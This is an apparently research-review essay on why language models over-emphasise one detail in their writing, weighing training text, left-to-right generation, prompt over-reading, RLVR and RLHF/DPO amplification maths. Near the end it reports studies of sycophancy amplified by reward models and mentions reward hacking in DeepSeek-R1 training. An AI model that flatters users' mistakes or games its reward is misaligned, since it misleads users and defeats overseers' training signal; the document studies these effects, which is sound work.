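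The generator also strengthens the influence of the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open model, makes a picture by removing noise in steps. As *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal* explains, an encoder based on CLIP turns the prompt into a sequence of numerical representations, which guide the picture as it forms. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Under classifier-free guidance, the generator predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

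ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the unfinished image, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, ε is the predicted noise and ε̂ is the prediction the generator uses. The guidance scale, w, multiplies the difference between the predictions with the prompt and with the empty prompt. At w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At w = 7.5, a common default, a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.15.

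Guidance amplifies whatever the prompt changes in the picture, so it has more effect on the scarf than on the father's death. But it applies to the whole prompt, not just the scarf. If the prompt also mentioned cardboard boxes, guidance would strengthen those too.

The order in which a prompt names objects also affects which ones appear in the image. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) tested prompts that named three objects and found that the first appeared most often and the third least often. An image might therefore leave out a scarf named at the end of the prompt, or leave out the sisters if the scarf is named first.

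*Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2022) describes a more extreme case. DALL-E 2 redrew a picture containing several objects and some text, working from CLIP's representation of it, and the new picture mainly contained objects connected with the text. The text had largely displaced the other elements, but the researchers selected this example to make the point, and the input was an image rather than a written prompt.

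People often add emphasis to prompts deliberately. *What's in a text-to-image prompt?* examined 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts and found that words for mood, lighting and level of detail, such as "cinematic lighting", were among the most frequent categories. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* found that Midjourney users added more "magic words" and repeated more words as they revised their prompts. Captions of the resulting images showed no similar rise, which suggests that users were adapting to the generator.

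A language model that expands image prompts may have learned the same habit from text like this, but neither study tested such a model. This gap is important because expanding "two sisters in a flat" into a paragraph is a writing task, in which the model could over-emphasise a detail before the image generator draws anything.

### A loop between a captioner and an image generator

Small choices about what to mention can build up when a captioner and an image generator use each other's output. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected SDXL to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 100 varied prompts at each of seven temperatures, which control the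 randomness of LLaVA's wording, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents about a fragile peace deal. The early pictures showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. The setting then replaced the politics as the subject, with later pictures showing people reading in a library, then the library itself, and finally a luxurious room with a red colour scheme.

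Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions from all 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. They used a statistical rule to choose the number of groups, and some groups are broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. The runs therefore ended in more than 12 different pictures, but in a much narrower range than they started from.

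Temperature is unlikely to explain why the pictures settled into similar scenes. It changed how much the descriptions varied from round to round, but the same kinds of scene appeared at every setting. A quirk of SDXL or LLaVA is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because the pictures again settled into groups of similar scenes when the researchers tried all 16 pairings of four generators and four captioners, with 40 runs each. The choice of captioner explained about 13.6% of the variation in how much descriptions changed between rounds, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator. The measure probably overstated the captioner's influence, because it compared descriptions rather than pictures.

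Hintze and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged storms and dramatic lighting. They did not test a plainer instruction. The 50-word limit also forced the model to leave things out. They considered allowing longer descriptions but found that their similarity scores were not comparable across lengths.

The generator receives only the latest description, so a detail that LLaVA leaves out is lost unless it returns by chance. If the scarf has a 90% chance of surviving each round and never returns once lost, it has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 rounds (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99% per round, the chance is about 82%. A small preference for one detail in each description could therefore determine what the final picture is about.

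The image generator can also add details that aren't in the prompt. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a similar loop that began with the prompt "a happy day". The pictures drifted from a wedding photoshoot to a generic walk in a garden, though all of them still fitted the original words. Once the captioner mentioned an invented detail, it became part of the next prompt.

This resembles what Frederic Bartlett saw when people passed stories and pictures along a chain from memory. Hintze and colleagues note that he described the changes as levelling (simplification), sharpening (emphasising particular details) and assimilation to what people already knew. Their experiment doesn't separate these processes, because they measured the overall similarity of descriptions and did not track which details each round kept, dropped or emphasised.

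The main result, that many different beginnings led to similar endings, is therefore closer to mode collapse than to over-emphasis. Each run also repeats the process 100 times, so bias accumulates and the endings exaggerate what a person would see in a single caption.

### Uneven emphasis without preference judgements

CLIP provides the clearest evidence that uneven emphasis can arise without preference-based fine-tuning. It learned by matching images with captions, without anyone choosing between two answers. Yet *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP could barely locate a person in pictures dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus. The paper partly attributes this to web captions, which reward a model for focusing on the main object and its surroundings.

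The order of words in training text seems to matter too. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports that moving the first part of a text to the end lowered the score of Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, by 0.303, and that of a variant called Shuffled Long-CLIP by 0.199. If shuffling the training text made the difference, the usual order of captions explains only part of the bias towards early words.

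CLIP doesn't write essays or stories, though, and its bias doesn't consistently favour small details. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP relied much more on a picture's overall label than on descriptions such as "blue eyes". The evidence shows that training on captions can distort emphasis, but not that it makes a model over-emphasise one detail when writing.

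For systems that do write, the evidence is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues suspect that their models rely on size because the training images have a large, central subject and the captions describe it, but they say the causes remain unexplored. Murlidaran and Eckstein say that the five newer models in their study learned partly from human feedback, and mention no such training for the four older ones. The caption about the baseball hat came from an older model, so a captioner can apparently waste words on a minor detail without preference training. However, this is only one caption, and the older models were also much worse at recognising scenes.

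LLaVA could have picked up habits indirectly from a preference-tuned model, as Olmo 3 could have, because its developers used supervised fine-tuning on examples partly written by GPT-4. Hintze and colleagues attribute the endings of their runs to the images and captions in the training data, but they did not vary that data.

Emphasis in captions can also change without preference judgements. In *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), a paper on descriptions for people with low vision, adding information about what people find salient raised the captions' agreement with human judgements of salience from 0.73 to 0.79. Researchers could isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning by giving Wen and colleagues' photographs to the same vision-language model just before and just after that stage, and asking for a paragraph instead of a sentence.

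## What could cause it other than preference-based fine-tuning?

Over-emphasis has at least four possible causes other than preference-based fine-tuning. It could come from the text that models learn from, from writing one token at a time, from treating every detail in a prompt as important, or from reinforcement learning that rewards self-correction. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, if the cause is training text, base models should over-emphasise too, and if the cause is writing one token at a time, over-emphasis should increase as a text gets longer.

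Many of the available tests concern a related habit, rejecting one thing to stress another. In the story about the two sisters, an example might be "It wasn't a scarf. It was an apology." This is useful when a reader might believe the rejected part. Otherwise, it gives the second part emphasis that the rest of the text doesn't justify.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) checked for this difference in Mandarin. In answering 1,061 Chinese prompts, five commercial models used the Mandarin form of "not X but Y" between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as human writers did. Of 307 classified uses by the models, 24.1% rejected something that the context gave no reason to bring up, and another 28.0% repeated a correction or settled nothing that was still open. For example, one commentary denied that Messi's World Cup title was only about winning, though nobody had suggested it was.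 Among 33 human uses, the shares were 12.1% and 21.2%. The comparison is rough because a model assigned the labels and the human sample is small, but it is one of the few that check whether emphasis was called for.

### The text that models learn from

Much of the text in a base model's training data is written to make a point stand out. Oremus (2026), in the Atlantic article *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, recalls a frozen-pizza slogan from the 1990s, "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno." Motivational posts need a line people will share. School essays have to impress an examiner, and a Kenyan writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* remembers learning to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" where "walked" would do. Short fiction has a convention, known as Chekhov's gun, that a gun on the wall early in the story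 should go off before the end. A model trained on thousands of such stories might well predict that if a story mentions a scarf, the scarf will matter later.

A base model learns to match the frequencies in its training text. If one human essay in ten ends on a grand closing line, a model that predicts essays well should write such endings about as often. Training text can therefore explain where a model learned the habit, but for the model to do it more than people do, something else must make it imitate the wrong kind of text, where such endings are more common.

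An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose motivational posts contain 12 emphatic lines per 1,000 words, all other text contains one, and these posts make up a tenth of the training data. The training data then averages 2.1 emphatic lines per 1,000 words. If fine-tuning led the model to write essays in a style halfway between the posts and everything else, the rate would be 6.5, about three times the average, even though the model had learned no new kind of sentence.

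Base models mostly don't show habits related to over-emphasising one element, which suggests that training text isn't enough by itself to cause it. Peng and colleagues gave their prompts to 12 versions of open models from five families, including each family's base model. Ten of the 12 used "not X but Y" at roughly half the human rate or less, so at least three of the five base models did.

Em dashes give a similar result. Wikipedia's guide to AI writing, as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), links models' em dashes to sales-like writing that over-emphasises clauses, and attributes them to novels in the training data. Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) instead attributes them to the formatting of web documents, where dashes mark boundaries between items and sections. Either source should affect a base model. Yet in Freeburg's test, the base version of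 Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, used only 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with an average of 3.23 in eight published essays. Almost any writer who uses em dashes at all would reach 0.49, so it is weak evidence for the latent tendency that Freeburg infers from it. The human average isn't a precise standard either, because the eight essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

Research on overused words has produced a similar result. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on emphatic self-correction by language models, reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that raw training data was responsible for models' overuse of words such as "delve". All of these findings concern words, punctuation or one type of sentence. A base model could use few em dashes and still put the scarf in every scene, so fixation might still come from training text.

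#### Examples written by other models

Models are also trained on text written by other models, as Olmo 3 was during SFT. An engineer at Pangram told Oremus that this is one reason such habits are hard to remove. If over-emphasis spreads this way, it should appear or increase during SFT.

Peng and colleagues found small increases of this kind in "not X but Y" in all five families of open models. The largest increase was 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters, while the commercial models' rates on the same measure ranged from 1.10 to 3.13. Two of the five increases are also doubtful. The one for OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, becomes a decrease if answers that reached the length limit are excluded, and much of the rate in another family came from a few answers that repeated themselves.

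A small habit could still become a large one if each generation of models exaggerated the previous generation's habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing.) For each of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical, effusive tone that they call bliss, they trained a model on a small set of examples showing the trait, had it write new examples, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. They then repeated the process with the new copy's output. Another model scored each generation's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

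Under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples in each round, bliss lasted for 20 generations without getting stronger. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that started from 24 examples, but it almost disappeared by the sixth generation in a run that started from 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, the trait never grew. They also trained base models on free-form documents, which is closer to how a model learns from the web. Traits grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials.

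DPO was the exception. Traits grew reliably when each generation continued from the previous model and learned to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly stopped the growth. The bliss answers also became shorter and more repetitive, with lines such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." This looks a lot like constant emphasis, though Roe and colleagues scored bliss and did not measure emphasis. A base model trained on documents written in a hostile persona also ended up writing clipped, repetitive sentences, so DPO is not the only cause of that style.

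None of the seven traits is over-emphasis, the models were fairly small, and each trait had only 12 test questions. If over-emphasis behaves like these traits, a model trained on another model's stories would over-emphasise about as much as its teacher, or less. Demonstrations could then explain how over-emphasis spreads from one company's models to another's, but not how the teacher acquired it.

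### Writing one token at a time

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen. A fairly arbitrary choice can therefore influence the rest of the story.

Repetition is the best-known example. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues that the probability of repeating a sequence increases with each repetition. A model that has written the same sentence twice is more likely to write it a third time, and then even more likely to write it a fourth. The paper lists a 2019 study by Holtzman and colleagues among those that found repetition in models of different sizes. It also notes that training data contains a lot of repetitive text, from which models can learn that repeated passages tend to continue.

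In fixation, the scarf comes back in new words each time, so it isn't a loop in this strict sense. But the same feedback could work on topics. Let k be the number of paragraphs that have mentioned the scarf so far, and suppose the chance that the next paragraph mentions it is

p = 0.1 + 0.1k

so that each mention adds ten percentage points. In a story of ten paragraphs, if the first happens to mention the scarf, an average of 3.7 paragraphs will do so in total. If the first doesn't, the average is 1.4. Without the feedback, the averages would be 1.9 and 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they show how a chance mention near the beginning could decide what a story ends up being about.

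The blogger recordcrash, in *How to Identify AI-Written Web Fiction*, describes something like this in long stories. Once a story has fallen into a set of similar clichés, the model keeps returning to them, whereas even a bad human writer will notice and give them a rest. This is one reader's impression, but if the feedback explanation is right, over-emphasis should indeed get worse as a text goes on. A model that writes the same story several times should also over-emphasise different details, because its chance choices at the start will differ.

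Tests on long fiction support the prediction about length, at least for repetition. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, examined LongWriter-Zero-32B. This model wrote about 10,000 words whether the prompt called for 2,000 or 12,000. Its repetition increased with length, and in a typical story 58% of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier ones. But POLARIS-9B, the paper's own smaller model, hardly repeated itself on the same tests. It presumably also writes from left to right, so writing this way allows repetition but doesn't make it inevitable.

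It seems a model can fall into a loop without losing track of the plan. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) traced a model's attention, meaning how strongly it drew on different parts of the text, during a chapter that had begun to repeat itself. The model could still draw on material from outside the chapter, but its attention swung back and forth in time with the repeated text. This is a single example of a severe failure, and it may have little in common with a well-written story that gives a scarf too much emphasis.

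Peng and colleagues' results on "not X but Y" are closer to over-emphasis. Uses that the context called for typically came about a third of the way through an answer, those that brought up something irrelevant came just past the middle, and redundant ones came 86% of the way through. The feedback explanation predicts this drift, but a simpler explanation is that answers often end with a summary, where it is natural to repeat a correction. Phrases that introduce a summary preceded about a third of the redundant uses, compared with 8% of those the context called for.

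#### The easiest next word

Several experts suggested to Oremus that "not X but Y" is also a way of hedging. After the words "This is", many descriptions of the subject could follow, and it is hard to predict which one will. Continuing with "not just" is safer. The model can then use the obvious description as X, which makes it easier to find a more striking one for Y.

The way a model picks its words could turn an occasional phrase into a habit. Suppose that after "This is" the word "not" has a probability of 10%, and 50 possible descriptions share the other 90%, or 1.8% each. "Not" is then the most likely single word. Developers often run models at a temperature (T) below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the chance of "not" rises from 10% to 38%. At T = 0.1, it is almost 100%.

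If this were enough to cause the habit, base models should show it at low temperatures. Peng and colleagues ran their open models at a temperature of 0.1 on about two-thirds of the prompts and 0.7 on the rest, and most still used the construction less than people did. The hedging theory is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it might add to a preference that a model acquired in some other way.

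*Artificial Epanorthosis* gives a smaller role to writing from left to right, because a model can't go back and delete an overdone line before anyone sees it, as a human writer can. A second draft should then help, but revision did not remove the habit when Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) tested it in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They had models write research papers and revise them in response to a review, then counted "rather than" and endings of the form "X, not Y", both of which stress one thing by rejecting another. For papers based on titles and abstracts from 2019, revision by GPT-5.6-sol raised the rate of "rather than" from 1.62 to 1.98 per 1,000 words. Revision by GPT-6-sol lowered it slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84, but increased the use of "X, not Y". The reviews focused on methods and evidence, however, so the models had no particular reason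 to tone down their style.

### Treating everything in the prompt as relevant

People who ask for a story usually mention only what they care about. The philosopher Paul Grice described a similar principle in conversation, where speakers are expected to say only what is relevant and to give no more information than the exchange requires. Training on cooperative text could therefore lead a model to treat a detail in the prompt, such as a blue scarf, as important to the story, when the user may only have been picturing the scene.

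This explanation predicts that what the model over-emphasises will change with the prompt. If the user swaps the scarf for a green kettle, the story should over-emphasise the kettle instead, and if the prompt mentions neither, both should mostly disappear from the story. It also predicts that a detail from the prompt will get more space than a similar detail the model made up.

Shi and colleagues (2023) studied how irrelevant context distracts language models, and more recent studies have looked at how irrelevant details affect the content of a model's writing. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that details in a prompt influenced the answer when they shouldn't have, which they call semantic leakage. For example, a person's fondness for yellow can influence the job that a model gives them. They found this leakage in 13 models that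 were leading at the time, in languages other than English as well as in English, and in several kinds of writing task.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends this to creative writing. The researchers gave a model a secret, told it to hide the secret, and had it write a text on an unrelated subject. A second model then read the text and tried to tell which of two possible secrets the writer had been given. The secret still influenced the themes of the text. This is good evidence that content in a prompt can affect a story against the user's wishes. A model may also struggle to keep a minor detail from the prompt, such as a scarf, in the background.

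However, leakage can occur without over-emphasis. A secret could be detectable from slight changes in imagery throughout the text, whereas the scarf openly dominates its story. A scarf mentioned once in passing would also have come from the prompt, but the user would have no reason to complain. To connect leakage to over-emphasis, a researcher would have to measure how much of the text the detail takes up, as well as whether it has any influence.

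*Can You Keep a Secret?* also cites a 2025 study by Smilga, which found that larger models leak more. Repetition loops, by contrast, are more common in smaller models, according to *Repetitions are not all alike*. Using a larger model might therefore reduce fixation if the cause is something like a loop, but may not if the cause is over-reading the prompt.

Over-reading the prompt can't explain every case. The encyclopedia passage that called the founding of a Catalan statistics office pivotal inflated a basic fact that any article on the office would have to mention. Models can also over-emphasise objects they invented themselves. People over-read prompts too. A student who has to write an exam story containing a blue scarf will probably make the scarf important to the plot, assuming the examiner included it for a reason.

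### Self-correction and opposites

*It's Not Just X. It's Y*, a newsletter essay from Cybernetic Forests, suggests that "not X but Y" and similar emphatic phrases may come from RLVR, which trains models on problems with checkable answers. Its example is two friends trying to remember which day they saw a weird dog. They rule out Thursday, because one of them was out of town, then Wednesday, and arrive at Friday. Models often solve mathematics problems similarly, proposing an answer, rejecting it and trying another. When the final answer is correct, RLVR makes all the text that led to it more likely, including the rejections. The habit of rejecting one thing before asserting another might then carry over into essays and stories, even though they contain no wrong answer to rule out.

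The essay offers no test, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, emphatic contrasts should become more common when a model goes through RLVR. Other words from this kind of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively", might also be expected to turn up in finished essays. Those words don't seem to be as well known as signs of AI writing as "not X but Y" is, but a model could learn to use "wait" only in its reasoning and still use the contrasts in its essays.

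Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a small test on Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after RLVR. Each version wrote roughly 90 papers from real titles and abstracts. With titles from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.09 times per 1,000 words before RLVR and 0.04 times after it. With titles from 2026, the rates were 0.22 and 0.21. "X, not Y" hardly appeared. RLVR therefore didn't add the habit to this model. But Tülu 3 8B is small, its papers were short, and most of them contained no "rather than", so a few extra uses would have changed the rates a lot. A larger model that has learned to correct itself at length might behave differently.

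The timing gives the conjecture some support. In the same study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used "rather than" about as often as human writers did in 2019, while GPT-5.6-sol used it roughly 15 times as often. Lambert reports that RLVR has grown over this period, but developers have presumably also changed their preference data, SFT examples and much else, so the increase could have several causes.

*Metannoying*, by Robbins, offers a different explanation for the "not X but Y" construction. Models represent a word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it appears, and opposites appear in similar contexts. People write "I like hot coffee" and "I like cold coffee", so "hot" and "cold" end up with similar numbers. In one well-known set of word representations, the nearest neighbours of "large" include both "huge" and "small". Robbins suggests that models have trouble recognising opposites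 internally, and that "not X but Y" gets around this by stating both words in the text.

This is also a conjecture, and a footnote to the essay weakens it. Robbins acknowledges there that newer models may distinguish opposites from synonyms in their inner layers, but suggests that they still rely on the explicit wording. Many examples of the construction don't involve opposites. In a victory speech from Peng and colleagues' study, a swimmer thinks not of touching the wall but of every morning of the past years. Difficulty with antonyms wouldn't produce that contrast. If the problem were how models represent words, we would also expect base models and older chatbots to overuse the construction. Most of Peng and colleagues' open models didn't, and neither did GPT-4o with "rather than".

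### Which of them can act together with preference-based fine-tuning?

Of the other possible causes, training text is the easiest to combine with preference-based fine-tuning. Judges can only reward what a model already writes at least occasionally, and models learn plenty of emphatic lines from slogans, school essays and short stories. Freeburg argues that models picked up the em dash from training text, and that judges' preferences explain why some companies' models use so many. The two causes may even share an origin, since the Kenyan pupils learned to use proverbs and grand verbs from examiners who rewarded them.

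If preference-based fine-tuning makes one model over-emphasise a single element, SFT on that model's answers can pass the habit to other models. Roe and colleagues' experiments suggest that the habit would be about as strong in those models, or weaker. A later round of preference training could then strengthen it again.

Writing one token at a time can make a small preference more visible within a single text. In the ten-paragraph example, suppose preference-based fine-tuning raised the starting chance of mentioning the scarf from 10% to 15%. The average number of paragraphs mentioning it would rise from 1 to 1.5 without feedback, and from 1.6 to 2.4 with feedback. *Artificial Epanorthosis* similarly proposes that RLHF is probably the decisive source of emphatic self-correction, which stays in the text because the model can't delete what it has written.

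If a prompt mentions a scarf, a model that treats every detail as relevant will tend to write stories in which the scarf matters. If judges take this as a sign of careful reading, preference-based fine-tuning will reinforce the tendency.

Whether preference judges can reward a habit introduced by RLVR depends on the order of training. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, RLVR comes after DPO, so the DPO judges never see any contrasts it might add. In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning comes first, so judges who prefer "not X but Y" could reward a habit that began in training on mathematics problems.

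## How could preference-based fine-tuning produce over-emphasis?

The usual argument that preference-based fine-tuning causes over-emphasis has three steps. First, a rater compares two texts quickly and prefers the one with a striking line or an obvious theme. Second, a reward model learns to give such texts higher scores. Third, training makes them far more common. The third step follows from the mathematics of training, under assumptions that real training only partly meets. The first two are mostly assumed, because the evidence for them concerns novelty or writing quality in general rather than over-emphasis.

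### From a quick comparison to a reward

Suppose a rater is comparing two versions of the story about the sisters and has twenty more pairs to judge before lunch. In one version, the younger sister hangs the scarf on its hook and locks the door. The other adds that some things keep us warm long after they are gone. A rater who skims both can at least tell what the second version was about, and may mistake that for skill. A slower reader might notice that nothing the scarf does in the plot justifies the added line.

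Lay readers and experts do seem to prefer different texts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes some studies in which lay readers often preferred AI-generated texts, even to Shakespeare, and others in which expert judges consistently favoured human ones. Untrained raters may well reward something that experts don't, but these studies don't show that it is emphasis.

Experts can be swayed by striking wording too. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used a language model to score passages for novelty, then compared the scores with experts' choices between pairs of passages. A passage's odds of being preferred rose by a factor of 1.88 for each one-unit lead in novelty. But novel wording can also suit its context. The model gave a second score for roughly that, which is closer to measuring whether emphasis is earned. This score did not predict the experts' choices, but the model was also worse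 at assigning it than at scoring novelty.

In the second step, the reward model learns from a record of which answer raters preferred, without their reasons. It can therefore start rewarding closing maxims even if raters don't like them. If the winning stories mostly come from a stronger model that ends its stories with maxims, and the losing ones mostly from a weaker model that doesn't, the maxims will predict the winner about as well as the plot does.

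Preference-based fine-tuning would produce over-emphasis only if the reward model were also poor at telling earned emphasis from unearned. A reward model that could tell them apart would raise the score of a line about the scarf only in stories where, say, the sisters had quarrelled over it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that reward models can do this. The paper tested them on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts for which people had stated a preference. The texts in each pair were similar in length and free of mistakes in grammar or fact. Standard reward models agreed with people 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while models that wrote out their reasoning before scoring reached 81.8%.

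This result also weakens the second step, because a reward model that hardly tracks people's taste in writing might also miss any taste they have for emphasis.

### How training enlarges a small preference

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. For that to be true, r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer y to a given prompt, where π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best one. Rearranging gives

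π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution.

Now divide the possible answers into emphatic and plain ones, and suppose that every emphatic answer scores Δr more than every plain one. Adding up the probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other cancels Z and leaves

odds of an emphatic answer after training = odds before × exp(Δr/β)

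In an invented example, raters prefer the emphatic version 62% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a Δr of about 0.5. If β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of an emphatic text by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. If 10% of the starting model's texts are emphatic, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 1.35 to 1, so about 58% of the trained model's texts are emphatic.

A β of 0.2 amplifies preferences less than the values normally used. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two answers, β is 0.1, and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. The table applies the odds formula to other invented preferences, assuming in every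 case that 10% of texts are emphatic before training.

| How often raters prefer the emphatic version | Δr | Emphatic texts after training, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 58% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 38% | −0.5 | 0.9% | 0.07% | under 0.001% |

A habit too rare to notice in the starting model can become common in this way. With Δr at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the share of emphatic texts rises from one in a thousand to about one in eight. Peng and colleagues found low rates of "not X but Y" in most base models, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

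A 62 to 38 split is not unusual. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the preference data they used, and note that much of it is probably noise. A 62% preference could also mean that everyone leans slightly towards emphasis, or that 62 raters in a hundred always choose it and 38 always reject it. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so in the second case the 38 lose nearly all their influence at a low β. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly warns that errors in combining people's preferences can look minor in the reward model and become large after optimisation.

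The example's most doubtful assumption is that emphatic and plain texts differ in nothing else that the reward model scores. Real emphatic stories might also be longer or have thinner plots, and either difference could strengthen or cancel the effect.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't require every emphatic text to have the same advantage. A feature becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers that have the feature than among those that don't. (They define β the other way up, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation.)

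Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose nine in ten emphatic stories score 0.2 below the plain ones, and one in ten scores a full point above them. Emphatic stories then score lower on average, but training at β = 0.2 still raises their share from 10% to about 63%. Nearly all of that 63% are the high-scoring ones. If the reward model can distinguish earned emphasis from unearned, and these stories score highly because theirs is earned, training has produced good emphatic stories and no over-emphasis.

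Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correct ones. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher on average and less common on the others. This is good evidence that selecting for reward amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, though Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation does not create these biases. The experiment does not show that reward models favour over-emphasis.

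The formula also describes an end point that real training may never reach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the AI company DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. More steps with these rewards risked reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. The 58% figure is therefore better read as a sign of the effect's direction and possible size than as a prediction.

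### One text at a time

The reward for an answer depends only on that answer and its prompt. If a closing line about the scarf adds half a point to one story, a similar line will add half a point to each of a hundred stories, so the collection scores highest when all hundred have one. Someone who read the whole collection might want that kind of ending in ten of them. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that the reward in RLHF doesn't account for diversity.

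Slocum and colleagues trained a small model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. In both of the stories they print, the doctor is called Amelia and the relative is her father. One ends with "the delicate dance of life and death", a grand phrase for a two-sentence story. They don't print the model's stories from before DPO, so DPO may not have caused that ending.

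Raters can still notice when a single story gives too much attention to a scarf, so this argument mainly explains how a device comes to appear in every text. But how much emphasis readers tolerate also depends on what they have read before. A closing maxim may seem earned to a rater seeing it for the first time, but not to someone who uses the model every day and has seen it two hundred times. Some of what users call over-emphasis may therefore have seemed proportionate to the raters.

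Once over-emphasis is common, preference-based fine-tuning could also have trouble removing it. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a reward model can learn whether a feature makes answers better only from comparisons between an answer that has the feature and one that doesn't. If 94% of a model's stories are emphatic, only about 11% of random pairs will include both an emphatic story and a restrained one, so raters will have few chances to show any preference for restraint.

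### Answers that display what the user asked for

A grader often has to check whether an answer followed the prompt. If the user mentioned a blue scarf, the grader may look for one, and a story that puts it in the first and last lines makes it easy to find. Suppose a skimming grader misses any given mention 20% of the time. If the story mentions the scarf three times and the misses are independent, the grader misses all three less than 1% of the time. If a story that seems to lack the scarf loses the comparison, repeating it reduces the risk of losing, with little downside.

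Rubrics, the written criteria that graders follow, could add to this. A checklist item such as "the story includes a blue scarf" gives credit for including the scarf, and a story loses nothing by overusing it unless another item covers proportion. Broader instructions can both encourage and discourage overuse. Arena-Hard, a widely used test of chatbots, has a standard prompt for LLM judges, which *EnGRICH* (2026) reproduces. It defines a relevant answer as one in which all parts connect closely to the request or suit it, and a story that returns to the scarf in every scene easily meets that definition. But its criteria also include not being "verbose or excessive", which should count against the same story.

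This explanation rests on reasoning about what graders might do. Like the idea that models over-read prompts, it applies only to details in the prompt. The two explanations are hard to separate, but if graders are responsible, a model should emphasise such details more after preference-based fine-tuning than before it.

### When the judge is a model

An LLM judge can have biases of its own. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged using the Arena-Hard format. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the results, discarded close calls and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. These precautions reduce the influence of an answer's position and length, but none of them concerns emphasis.

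The Arena-Hard prompt also has the judge write its own answer first and compare the others with it. If the judge would have ended its own story on the scarf, that ending may seem normal in another story. Similarly, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions in training V3.

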